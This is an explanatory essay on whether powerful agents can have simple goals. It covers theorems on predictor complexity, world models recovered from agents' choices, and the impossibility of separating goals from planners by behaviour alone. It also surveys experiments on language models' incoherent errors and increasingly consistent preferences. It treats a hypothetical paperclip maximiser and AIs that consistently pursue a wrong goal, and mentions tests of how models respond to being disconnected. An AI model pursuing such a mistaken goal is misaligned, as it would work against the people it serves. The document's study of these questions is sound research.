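### Why a powerful predictor cannot be simple

Shane Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, studied predictors that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess each bit before seeing it. He considered only computable sequences, which are those that some program can generate. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however long that takes. Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*, where complexity again means description length, must itself have a complexity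 of about *n* or more.

The proof constructs a sequence that always contradicts the predictor:

1. Take any predictor, get its guess for the first bit, and write down the opposite.
2. Show it that bit, get its next guess, and write down the opposite again. Continue forever. The predictor is wrong every time, so it never learns this sequence.
3. A program can generate the sequence by running the predictor and flipping each guess. This program is only slightly longer than the predictor, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor.
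4. If the predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*, this one must have a complexity above *n*. The predictor's own complexity is therefore at least *n*, minus a constant for the flipping instruction.

Every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence. For example, a predictor that first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last bit will repeat gets every bit of 101010... wrong, though almost any other predictor would learn that sequence at once.

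Guessing at random does not help the predictor, because the program can work out which bit the predictor is less likely to guess and write that one. The argument also works for measures of complexity that include running time, because flipping a bit takes almost no time.

Legg describes a predictor that nearly reaches this minimum. To predict all sequences of complexity up to *n*, it runs every program of length *n* or less in parallel and copies one whose output matches the sequence so far. Some programs stop producing output, and no general method can identify them in advance, so Legg builds in the number of programs that continue forever. The predictor waits until that many programs have produced the next bit, then makes its guess. Writing down the number takes about *n* + 1 + 2 log₂(*n* + 1) bits. For *n* = 1,000, that is about 1,021 bits, plus a constant for the rest of the code.

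AIXI can learn any computable sequence despite its short definition, but Legg's theorem covers only predictors that a computer can run.

### Which sequences need a complex predictor

The theorem concerns the worst case over all sequences up to a given complexity. A very simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, a sequence of a million random bits followed by endless zeros has a complexity of about a million. A predictor that always guesses 0 makes many mistakes at first and none afterwards, so it learns the sequence by Legg's definition.

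Legg also proves that some individual sequences can be learned only by complex predictors, but those sequences are extremely hard to compute. One short, fixed predictor learns every sequence for which some program produces the *n*th bit within 2ⁿ steps, for all large enough *n*. At the hundredth bit, that allows about 10³⁰ steps. Any process that people could feasibly simulate would easily meet this condition.

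But the short predictor is useless in practice. To predict the 101st bit, it runs every program of up to 100 bits for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, or about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps in total. As with perfect chess, the description is short because the program does an enormous amount of computation. Legg suggests that a more realistic theory would limit the resources of both the predictor and the program that generates the sequence, and would take into account how quickly the predictor learns. He expects such a theory to be much harder to analyse.

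He points out that the theorem extends to agents that learn from reward, because they have to predict which actions will bring it. A very powerful agent of this kind must therefore be complex, whatever it is rewarded for. But for worlds like ours, the theorem doesn't settle whether the machinery must have a long description or could have a short one but run very slowly.

### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

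*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of long tasks must have an internal model of its environment. Anyone who can query such an agent can work out from its choices how its environment behaves. For these agents, the result contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that an intelligent agent does not need an internal model because it can keep looking at the world instead.

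The theorem concerns environments with a finite number of states, where the agent can get from any state to any other. At each step, the agent observes its current state and chooses an action. Each action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and a world model is a complete list of these probabilities.

The agent is goal-conditioned, meaning it takes a goal as an input. A goal may be a series of sub-goals to achieve in order, and its depth is the number of sub-goals. For example, "Clean the kitchen, then clean the living room, then return to the charger" has a depth of 3. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or fetching an engineer, and its depth is then the number of sub-goals in the longest alternative.

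The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible one. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent achieves it at least 60% of the time. The theorem assumes the agent meets this standard for every goal up to depth *n*, although the proof uses only a small set of those goals.

The proof relies on offering the agent a choice. Suppose a machine produces a good paperclip with probability 0.6 each time someone presses its lever. The agent may either

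- raise a red flag, then press the lever 25 times and get at most *k* good paperclips; or
- raise a blue flag, then press it 25 times and get more than *k*.

The flag shows which alternative the agent has chosen. When *k* is small, "more than *k*" is the better bet, so an ideal agent raises the blue flag. It switches to red when *k* reaches 15, because 15 or fewer good paperclips are more likely than 16 or more. Dividing 15 by 25 gives 0.6, the probability that the machine produces a good paperclip. Similar choices reveal every other probability in the environment.

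Each press adds two sub-goals, pressing the lever and getting the right result, and the flag adds one more, so 25 presses give a depth of 51. More presses locate the switching point more precisely. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate worse. For a transition with probability *P*, Richens and colleagues prove that

error ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

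| True probability | Goal depth | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 201 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 501 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 0 | 0.02 |

Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 must encode an accurate model if it maintains that rate on deep enough goals, though the model can still be inaccurate about rare events. In the last row, the error can be twice the true probability, so the agent might treat an event that happens one time in a hundred as impossible.

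Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes are another exception. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent's choices put no limits on any of the probabilities if it is of this kind. To get a good paperclip on the next step, the agent only has to know which machine is more reliable. It would make the same choice whether the machines succeeded 90% and 80% of the time or 2% and 1%. If all the machines were equally reliable, any choice would be correct, and the agent would not have to know anything about them.

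### The test on trained agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random exploration, then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone.

| Depth setting used in the questions | Average error after 500 training steps | Average error after 10,000 training steps |
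|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

Deeper questions helped much more with the well-trained agents, presumably because the others lacked accurate knowledge to reveal. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of these agents, but the method still recovered good models from those that did well on average.

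These agents had explicit world models, which they learned from their wandering and used to plan. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model from behaviour, but it doesn't show that agents built without one will acquire one.

The theorem applies to any design, but it shows only that the policy contains the information. The agent need not plan with that information or store it in a separate part. A network full of learned shortcuts could satisfy the theorem even if nobody could give it a new kind of goal while it was running.

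### From behaviour to description length

A policy must contain whatever a short program can read off it, whether that is a goal or a world model. The method of Richens and colleagues is such a program, so

K(policy) ≥ K(extracted model) − K(reading program) − a small term

Here the policy includes what the agent would do for each goal it accepts.

Suppose a factory has 1,000 machines, each of which produces a good paperclip either 20% or 80% of the time, in no particular pattern. Recording which machines are good takes 1,000 bits. If an agent performs perfectly on goals of depth 51, we can infer each machine's success rate from the agent's choices with an error of at most 0.08, which is enough to tell the two kinds apart. The agent's description must therefore contain nearly all of the 1,000 bits, apart from any that the reading program supplies. This is true whether its designers built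 it to make paperclips or to cure diseases.

The minimum machinery that competence requires depends on how irregular the environment is and how much of it the agent has to handle. If all the machines were good, for example, one short rule would describe them, and the minimum would almost disappear.

We can infer little about the planner from the minimum. In chess, the world model is just the rules of the game, and this method does not measure the search or learned shortcuts that make a program play well.

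### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the full state of its environment. In 2026, two papers removed both assumptions.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the proof to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between the red and blue flags would always do at least half as well as the best agent, yet its choices would reveal nothing. For agents that do not choose at random, Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals, each with only two possible sequences of sub-goals, are enough. The error then shrinks roughly in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*, faster than in the original bound.

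Cifuentes proves that the result for random choices still holds when the agent cannot see the full state, or even when every state looks the same. This is possible because the goals in the proof refer to the hidden states. A blindfolded agent can move at random until it happens to press the lever 25 times. It needs knowledge only at the start, to decide which flag to raise, and it may achieve the goal without ever finding out that it has.

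Cifuentes acknowledges that this is odd. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent might not need to know the underlying world. The proof also gives the agent unlimited time, and Cifuentes warns that a penalty for slowness might make the result false. Both conditions matter for a paperclip maximiser, which would have to act on limited evidence and would make fewer paperclips if it wandered at random.

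Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, asks what an agent must be able to predict about its future observations. The agent bets on whether a certain sequence of actions will lead to a certain observation. It must do well on average but can fail badly at some bets. Nayebi proves that such an agent must usually choose the right side on bets that are not close to 50-50.

An agent would bet on the same side whether the chance of success was 60% or 90%, so these simple bets don't show how likely it thinks success is. Nayebi therefore considers agents that can also compare each bet with lotteries whose chances are known. An agent that prefers the bet to a 55% lottery but not to a 65% lottery must estimate the bet's chance of success as between 55% and 65%. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and perfect choices, the typical error in the recovered probability is at most 5 percentage points.

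He also proves that an agent sometimes needs memory. Suppose it faces a closed door that it either locked or left unlocked an hour ago. The door looks the same in both cases, but the right bet about whether it will open differs. An agent whose memory does not distinguish the two cases must bet badly in at least one of them.

In Nayebi's results, what an agent must represent depends on the tasks it has to perform well. No theorem of this kind can require an agent to make a distinction that never affects its success. But if two agents do almost perfectly on the same bets, and neither remembers anything irrelevant to them, then their memories must be the same except for how they are labelled, whatever each agent ultimately wants.

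### Agents with a single goal

All these theorems concern agents that can handle many goals or bets, but a paperclip maximiser has only one terminal goal. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) criticises the goals in the original theorem as unnatural, and asks how much someone could learn about an environment from the best policy for a single reward function.

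They consider an environment with *n* states and *m* actions, about which the observer initially knows nothing. There are *m*ⁿ possible policies. Swapping the labels on the actions turns an environment where one policy is best into an environment where another is best, so each policy is initially equally likely to be the best one. Finding out which policy is best therefore provides

*n* log₂ *m* bits

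of information about the environment. With 100 states and five actions, this is about 232 bits, the same as the number needed to write out a full table of actions for the 10 by 10 board.

In this setting, a perfect agent's policy contains the same amount of information about the world for every reward function, however simple or elaborate, unless the function gives all states the same reward. A perfect paperclip maximiser's policy therefore contains exactly as much information about the world as that of a perfect agent with complicated values. This supports the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, though the two policies may contain information about different things.

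The 232 bits are also far too few to specify all 49,500 independent numbers in a complete model of an environment with 100 states and five actions. A policy for one goal can leave out most of what a policy for many goals must contain.

The result covers only perfect policies that have no memory and never choose at random. It also assumes that the observer has no reason to expect one action to work differently from another. In practice, people know a lot about what actions do, and some goals need much less knowledge than others. For example, an agent that wants to stay in the room where it starts may only have to do nothing.

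A single goal can reveal much more if the agent has also learned values, which are its estimates of the future reward from each action. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to recover a world model from these estimates.

In a maze, a cell's value may depend only on its distance from the exit, so cells at equal distances have the same value. If the rewards vary slightly from cell to cell, nearly every cell has its own value, and you can tell from an action's value which cell it leads to. Letcher and colleagues prove that the values for almost any single reward function are enough to recover the whole maze, as long as actions have predictable results and the values are accurate.

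This stops working if an action's results depend on chance. An action that leads equally often to states worth 0 and 10 has the same expected value as one that always leads to a state worth 5. A second goal that assigns different values to these states can distinguish the two actions. In general, the method may need as many goals as states.

Letcher and colleagues also found that different goals can produce very similar world models. They trained agents to drive a simulated car that has to rock back and forth in a valley to climb the hill. One agent had four goals about the car's position, and another had four about its speed. The world models recovered from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true physics, measured by squared error.

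In another experiment, an agent controlled a robot arm and had four goals about the position of its fingertip. The researchers recovered its world model and used it to train new policies for moving the joints at particular speeds. These policies were nearly optimal, although none of the agent's goals had involved speed.

These are small environments with simple, predictable physics, where position and speed are closely connected. Some of the similarity between the two car models may also come from the method used to recover them. Still, the results are direct evidence that agents with different goals can learn nearly the same facts about the world.

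### Simple terminal goals and demanding instrumental goals

A paperclip maximiser would have to switch between many instrumental goals, such as repairing a furnace or winning a contract, and most would take many steps. If some part of the agent can take on such goals and reliably achieve them, that part is a goal-conditioned agent, and the theorem of Richens and colleagues can apply to it. In the theorem's idealised setting, that part must encode an accurate world model.

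An agent with a trivial terminal goal would need many of the same instrumental goals as one with elaborate, human-like values, so it may need an equally rich world model.

This is an inference rather than a theorem, because Richens and colleagues prove their result only for agents that accept many goals. An agent with one fixed goal need not have any part that accepts many goals. It might have learned a single policy that moves from mining to manufacturing without treating them as separate goals. For such an agent, the only guarantee is the much smaller amount of information that Harwood and colleagues calculate.

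The inference is strongest for an agent that faces varied and unfamiliar situations. A machine that always has the same ore, furnace and customers can follow a fixed routine. If a flood might close the mine or a competitor might buy the furnace, the agent has to be ready to pursue goals it has never needed before. A policy that could handle all these possibilities would have to contain much of the information that a goal-conditioned agent needs, even if it didn't represent goals separately.

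Even then, the world model does not have to cover everything. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) proves that if an agent that plans with a limited set of actions does well on deep tasks, its policy encodes an accurate model of what those actions do. The result implies nothing about other actions. For example, a paperclip maximiser could be competent without knowing anything about poetry, unless poetry helped it to persuade someone.

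Terminal goals can also add to what an agent must know. An agent that cares whether its computations are sentient must be able to tell which ones are, while a paperclip maximiser might need that ability only if it has to deal with people who care about sentience. Human-like values could therefore require a somewhat larger world model, even if the two agents share most of their instrumental goals.

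A simple goal needs a rich world model only if the goal is hard to achieve. "As many paperclips as possible" is short to state, but an agent pursuing it always has more to do. An agent that wants only one paperclip and starts with a full box beside it needs almost no machinery.

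## Whether behaviour shows where the planner ends and the goal begins

Richens and colleagues could recover a world model from an agent's choices because they had set its goals. Often an agent's goal is unknown, and an observer has to infer both the goal and the agent's competence from the same behaviour. The orthogonality thesis treats goals and competence as separate, and comparing their complexity requires distinguishing them.

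### Explanations that fit any behaviour

Suppose an agent controls a lift in a building with five floors. It goes up from floors 1, 2 and 3, and stays where it is on floors 4 and 5. It may like floors 4 and 5 equally, or it may want to be on floor 4 but not know how to go down. Both explanations predict the same action on every floor, so watching the lift for longer will not show which is correct.

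Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this problem arises for every policy and every reward function. They count as a planner any function that turns a reward function into a policy, however badly it plans. Some planner therefore produces any given policy from any given reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output that policy. The lift's agent might want to be on floor 1 and be very bad at getting there.

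The result assumes that the observer already knows the environment and what the agent would do in every state, so it does not depend on a shortage of data.

Three of the possible explanations are especially simple to construct, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them "degenerate". Below, "the rule" means the agent's actual policy in the lift example, which is to go up from the lowest three floors and stay on the other two.

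| Planner | Reward function | What the agent would be like |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule and ignores the reward | 0 for every action | It wants nothing and acts by rote |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for following the rule, 0 for anything else | It wants only to do what it already does |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for following the rule, 0 for anything else | It hates what it does and always does what it hates most |

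None of these sounds like a sensible account of a lift, but each predicts its behaviour perfectly.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by description length and argue that this principle does not eliminate the strange explanations.

Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy takes a million bits. By the earlier upper bound, any planner and reward function that produce this policy must together take about a million bits or more. The degenerate pairs come very close to this minimum because each consists of the policy plus a short wrapper, such as "give a reward of 1 for doing this". If the wrapper takes 100 bits, the pair takes at most 1,000,100 bits.

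Reversing both the goal and the planner also leaves behaviour unchanged. A sensible explanation of someone's behaviour might be that they want to be healthy and are fairly good at achieving it. Another explanation is that they want to be ill, but their planner pursues the opposite of whatever they want. This predicts the same behaviour and takes only a few more bits to describe, so choosing the simplest explanation cannot reliably distinguish a person's goal from its exact opposite.

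These results hold only for "reasonable" programming languages, in which the constructions add at most some small number of bits. Armstrong and Mindermann leave that number to intuition but argue plausibly that ordinary languages qualify. For example, picking the action with the highest reward takes only a short loop.

Counting running time as well as length does not help much. The planner that acts by rote runs about as fast as the policy itself. The greedy and anti-greedy pairs also stay simple if the planner can read the reward function's code, because the planner can then find the policy in that code and run it directly.

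The remaining claim is that a sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann present this as a conjecture and support it with mostly qualitative arguments. A sensible explanation has to specify how far each of a person's choices falls short of what they want. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. The explanation would have to state how much of each price was due to this bias, and why the bias was stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate explanations contain almost no such information, because the rote and greedy agents never make a mistake by their own standards and the anti-greedy agent always makes the worst one possible.

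People's judgements about what counts as a mistake also vary between cultures and individuals, and even with the order in which questions are asked. The policy alone may not determine which judgements to use, so a particular sensible explanation would need extra bits to specify them.

This conjecture is the weakest part of the case. If people really do act by combining goals with flawed reasoning, a sensible explanation can be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the policy. In physics, a "law" could list everything that ever happens and state that it happens. It would be only slightly longer than the shortest description of those events, but this is no reason to give up on Occam's razor in physics, because the shortest description probably uses the real laws.

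Even if the sensible explanation is the shortest, it is shorter than the degenerate pairs by only about the length of a wrapper, perhaps 100 bits in a million, and using a different language could remove that difference. It is shorter than the version with both signs reversed by just as little. The shortest program for a person might also have no part that corresponds to a planner or a reward function.

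### How complex the goal is depends on the explanation

The degenerate pairs put the complexity in opposite places. For a policy of a million bits, the possibilities include the following.

| Explanation | Complexity of the planner | Complexity of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Acts by rote | About 1,000,000 bits | Almost none |
| Greedy or anti-greedy | Almost none | About 1,000,000 bits |
| Rote in half of all situations, greedy in the rest | About 500,000 bits | About 500,000 bits |

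One proposal, which Armstrong and Mindermann had heard several times, is to accept only explanations whose planner and goal are about equally complex. This would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but a mixture of them, as in the last row, can divide the complexity in any proportion, including equally.

So behaviour alone cannot show how complex an agent's strategy machinery is compared with its goal. Any such comparison requires an assumption about the planner. The earlier lower bound on a policy's complexity also relies on one, because the program that inferred the goal from the behaviour treated every cell where the agent stays as a marked cell. If the agent sometimes stayed by mistake, the program would recover the wrong goal.

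### Trading beliefs for utilities

Observers can also confuse what an agent wants with what it believes. Suppose two agents must each choose whether to build a paperclip factory by a river or on a hill. The river factory makes 100 paperclips in a dry year and 20 in a flood year. The hill factory makes 50 in either. Agent A thinks the two kinds of year are equally likely and values every paperclip at 1. Agent B thinks a dry year is twice as likely as a flood year, but values a paperclip at ½ if it is made in a dry year and 1 if it is made in a flood year.

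| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a dry year | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Value of the river factory (dry, flood) | 100, 20 | 50, 20 |
| Value of the hill factory (dry, flood) | 50, 50 | 25, 50 |
| Expected value of the river factory | 60 | 40 |
| Expected value of the hill factory | 50 | 33.3 |

Both agents build by the river. They would also agree about any other pair of factories, because B's expected values are always two-thirds of A's. Doubling the weight of dry years in an agent's beliefs cancels out halving the value of what happens in them.

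Jessica Taylor's argument for treating beliefs and values alike uses a formula of this kind. She reasons that if the orthogonality thesis is false of beliefs, it is probably false of values too. But her formula works only if utility may depend on the state of the world as well as on the outcome. Agent B, for example, values the same 50 paperclips at 25 in a dry year and at 50 in a flood year. An agent that only counts paperclips cannot do this, so its choices reveal its beliefs. If the hill factory made 65 paperclips in either kind of year, a paperclip counter with A's beliefs would choose it over the river factory, where it would expect 60. One with B's beliefs would expect 73 from the river factory and choose that instead.

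The difficulty, which economists call the identification problem, is knowing that an agent's utility does not depend on the state of the world. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) illustrates it with a woman whose husband is paralysed but may recover. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her in both cases, Tsakas calculates, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovering. But she might value money more if they could enjoy it together. If a dollar would be worth three times as much to her after his recovery, her indifference implies that she thinks his chance is only 75%. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory of choice set the problem aside, admitted in a letter that it was serious.

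Tsakas's solution is to ask the wife about her husband's treatment instead. Suppose he has a 50% chance of receiving an experimental drug rather than a placebo, and she does not care which he got once she knows whether he recovered. Her bets on the drug then reveal her beliefs. For example, she might consider the drug 1.2 times as likely as the placebo if he recovers, but only 0.4 times as likely if he does not. Both figures fit only if she believes he has a 75% chance of recovering on the placebo. This method replaces a doubtful assumption about what she wants with a more plausible one, which could still fail if the drug had unpleasant side effects, because she might then care whether he had taken it.

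The post *probability is real and value is complex* shows a more radical way to trade beliefs for utilities. It draws each event as an arrow, with its probability on the horizontal axis and its probability times its utility on the vertical axis. Rotating all the arrows by the same modest angle changes both probabilities and utilities but preserves the agent's preferences. In the post's example, a traveller chooses between two paths without knowing which of two equally likely worlds they are in. In one, left leads to a golden city and right to bandits. In the other, left leads to a swamp and right to a pleasant village. The traveller goes left. After a 30-degree rotation, they still go left, but now believe that doing so lowers the chance of being in the golden city's world from 50% to about 25%.

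It would be odd if a traveller's choice of path were evidence about which world they were already in. Savage's axioms rule out the rotation, though the post treats this as cheating. One can also reject the rotated beliefs by insisting that a choice cannot be such evidence, but that is a further assumption about the agent.

### What an observer can learn by assuming competence

Methods for inferring a goal from behaviour, known as inverse reinforcement learning, usually assume that the agent is close to rational, which makes the goal much easier to infer. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), an observer who knows how the agent chooses, how its environment works and how much it discounts future rewards can recover its reward function up to one kind of change. If we ignore discounting, this change adds a bonus to the reward whenever the agent enters a state and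 subtracts the same bonus when it leaves.

Such bonuses, like the thousand-digit multiplier on the grid, can make the reward function much longer without affecting what the agent does. Behaviour therefore sets no upper limit on the goal's complexity, even when the planner is known and rational. An observer could define the agent's goal as the *shortest* reward function that fits its behaviour, which would at least give a definite answer.

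That answer is reliable only if the agent is competent. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) warns that if the assumed model of decision-making is wrong, the inferred reward may not be the agent's own. If the lift's agent wanted floor 4 but did not know how to go down, a method that assumed competence would wrongly identify floor 5 as its goal. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows for small errors by letting the agent's behaviour fit a reward slightly different from its real one. The inferred reward then works in new environments roughly as well as the agent's own behaviour would, so the agent's mistakes carry over.

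Even when an agent is competent and its goal is known, an observer cannot always predict what it will do in a new setting. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and correctly predicts the results of both. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Two world models fit all the earlier data equally well, but for the new patients, one predicts success rates of 20% and 80% for the two treatments, and the other predicts 80% and 40%. The AI would choose a different treatment under each model, and its past behaviour cannot show which one it learned. An observer who saw it choose the worse treatment might mistake a false belief for a bad goal.

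### Looking inside

Two agents with the same behaviour can have different code. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, and she stays in even though Bob is betting as if his were stronger. Perhaps she wants his money and has calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter him by losing, and his confidence has convinced her that she will lose. These goals are opposites. Her code would show whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she stayed in because she expected to win or because she expected to lose.

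This works only if the parts of the code mean what they seem to mean. A variable called "chance of winning" might represent something else, and the parts of brains and neural networks aren't labelled.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined the two approaches. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, to find its way to a goal square on a grid. Some grids contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. Its moves are consistent with a slight desire for keys, but also with wanting only to reach the goal square and planning badly.

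Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small programs that read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the model and the goal square, and some of the moves the model was planning. The model's actions broadly fitted this information, which is good evidence that it represented where it was trying to go. But the researchers knew what to look for because they had given the model its goal, and finding an unknown terminal goal would be much harder.

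*The syntax and semantics of goals* proposes that goals can override habits and can combine with each other and with knowledge of the world, which may help distinguish them from other parts of a mind. Someone who wants to run the Boston Marathon and avoid injury can combine these goals into a plan to run it safely. Researchers could look for a part of a network that works this way, though an agent that acted by rote would have no such part. If they changed only that part and the system pursued something else just as skilfully, they would have good reason to call it the goal.

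### Designs with the division built in

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can reply that they do not need to find the division in an agent's behaviour. They claim that certain agents are possible, and they can describe designs in which the programmer writes the planner and the goal separately. Armstrong, who co-wrote the result about degenerate pairs, therefore does not contradict himself by defending the thesis.

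The reply works well for agents that accept different goals as input. The search routine on the grid produces a suitable policy for each set of marked cells. Trying many goals would expose a rote planner, because it would produce the same policy every time. An observer could still claim that every goal means its opposite and that the planner is perverse, but this would change the complexity of each part by only a few bits. It therefore makes sense to ask whether the planner in such a design is as complex as the goal, and on the grid it need not be.

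The reply does not extend to people or to neural networks that nobody designed with a separate planner and goal. The claim that their strategy machinery is as complex as their goals has no definite meaning until someone specifies what counts as the goal, either by making assumptions about the planner or by finding the goal inside the system.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result also does not support Taylor's Obliqueness Thesis, which says that real agents do not divide neatly into beliefs and values. An agent with separate parts for beliefs and values can follow exactly the same policy as an agent without them, so behaviour cannot show which kind an agent is.

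## What trained AI systems show about competence and goals

Researchers can retrain an AI system and look inside it, as well as observe its behaviour. But the systems people have trained so far are a tiny sample of possible agents. Even if none of them combined great competence with a trivial goal, such an agent could still exist, so no experiment on them can refute the weak form of the orthogonality thesis.

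Experiments can test what training tends to produce. They can show whether people can change a system's goals without changing its competence, and whether greater competence leads to particular goals. Most of the evidence comes from language models.

### Errors with and without a pattern

A system might be competent and have no stable goal at all. An agent that wants the wrong thing should go wrong in the same direction every time, while an agent with no stable goal should go wrong in different ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this difference into a measurement. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

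error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the model's answers scatter around their average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. For example, if the right answer is 10, three models might perform as follows.

| Answers (equally likely) | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
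|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 11 or 15 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| 7 or 13 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |

If the correct answer is 10, a model that always answers 13 behaves as if it were aiming at 13. A model that sometimes answers 7 and sometimes 13 is also off by 3 each time, but its answers don't consistently point to any target other than 10.

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They usually collected at least 30 attempts per question.

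Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent than the shorter ones but about equally accurate.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more coherent on easy questions, but about as incoherent or more so on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. Incoherence can rise even when a model becomes more accurate and more consistent, because it measures variance as a share of total error. If bias² falls from 40 to 5 and variance from 20 to 10, incoherence doubles from 33% to 67%.

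In another experiment, networks of various sizes were trained to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that the networks' grasp of where to go improved faster than their ability to get there reliably.

Hägele and colleagues suggest that we should expect language models to be incoherent because very few of the systems that could produce long sequences of words or actions would consistently pursue one fixed goal. But training does not pick systems at random, so their rarity is weak evidence about what training will produce. A better reason to expect incoherence is that small errors accumulate over a long task unless something corrects them.

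Correction can greatly reduce incoherence. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to a question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. If a model starts with a bias² of 4 and a variance of 6, averaging six answers reduces the variance to 1 and the incoherence from 60% to 20%. An agent in the real world often cannot average over several attempts, because it cannot undo an action and try again.

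Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AIs are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their evidence has limits, most of which they acknowledge. They did not investigate what causes the incoherence, and they could measure bias only on tasks with a clear right answer. They also believe the training objectives for these tasks were close to what people wanted. If developers reward the wrong thing, the researchers expect bias to dominate as models improve, because variance and the model's own departures from its training objective both shrink. A system mistakenly rewarded for making paperclips would be such a case. The frontier models the researchers tested date from 2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones.

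The results are moderately good evidence that training can make a system very competent without giving it an equally stable goal. They don't count against the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, because they don't suggest that it is harder for a model to keep pursuing the goal of making paperclips than to keep pursuing a worthwhile one.

### Preferences that become more consistent with scale

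Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) seem to have reached the opposite conclusion in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them, answering only A or B. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, in case a model favoured the first one.

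Larger models had more definite preferences and fewer circular ones, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes produced circular preferences, compared with the 25% expected if a model chose by tossing a coin.

The researchers also tried to summarise each model's choices with a utility function. They assumed that the utility of an outcome varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ, with a standard deviation σ. The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is then

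P(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the parrot has an average utility of 1 and the property right has 0, and both have a standard deviation of 1, the model should choose the parrot about 76% of the time. Utilities fitted in this way predicted the choices of larger models more accurately.

Larger models also came closer to ideal agents in other ways. The utility they gave to a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible results, and they were more likely to value a situation according to what it would probably lead to. This last pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, so the models' knowledge of cause and effect seems to have influenced their preferences. When the models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest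 ones named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

All this suggests that competence brings more consistent preferences, as Jessica Taylor also expects. But a model with no preference still has to answer A or B, and it may answer consistently because its training text makes one answer more natural. Consistent answers are also weaker evidence of a goal than effort to achieve it would be, since a model might reliably choose the parrot over the property right without doing anything to obtain a parrot.

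The *content* of the models' preferences also became more alike as the models became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this happened because developers train large models on much of the same text. The trend would also fit the view that intelligent agents converge on the same goals, though shared training text is a simpler explanation. Testing between the two would require training equally capable models on very different text and checking whether their preferences still converged.

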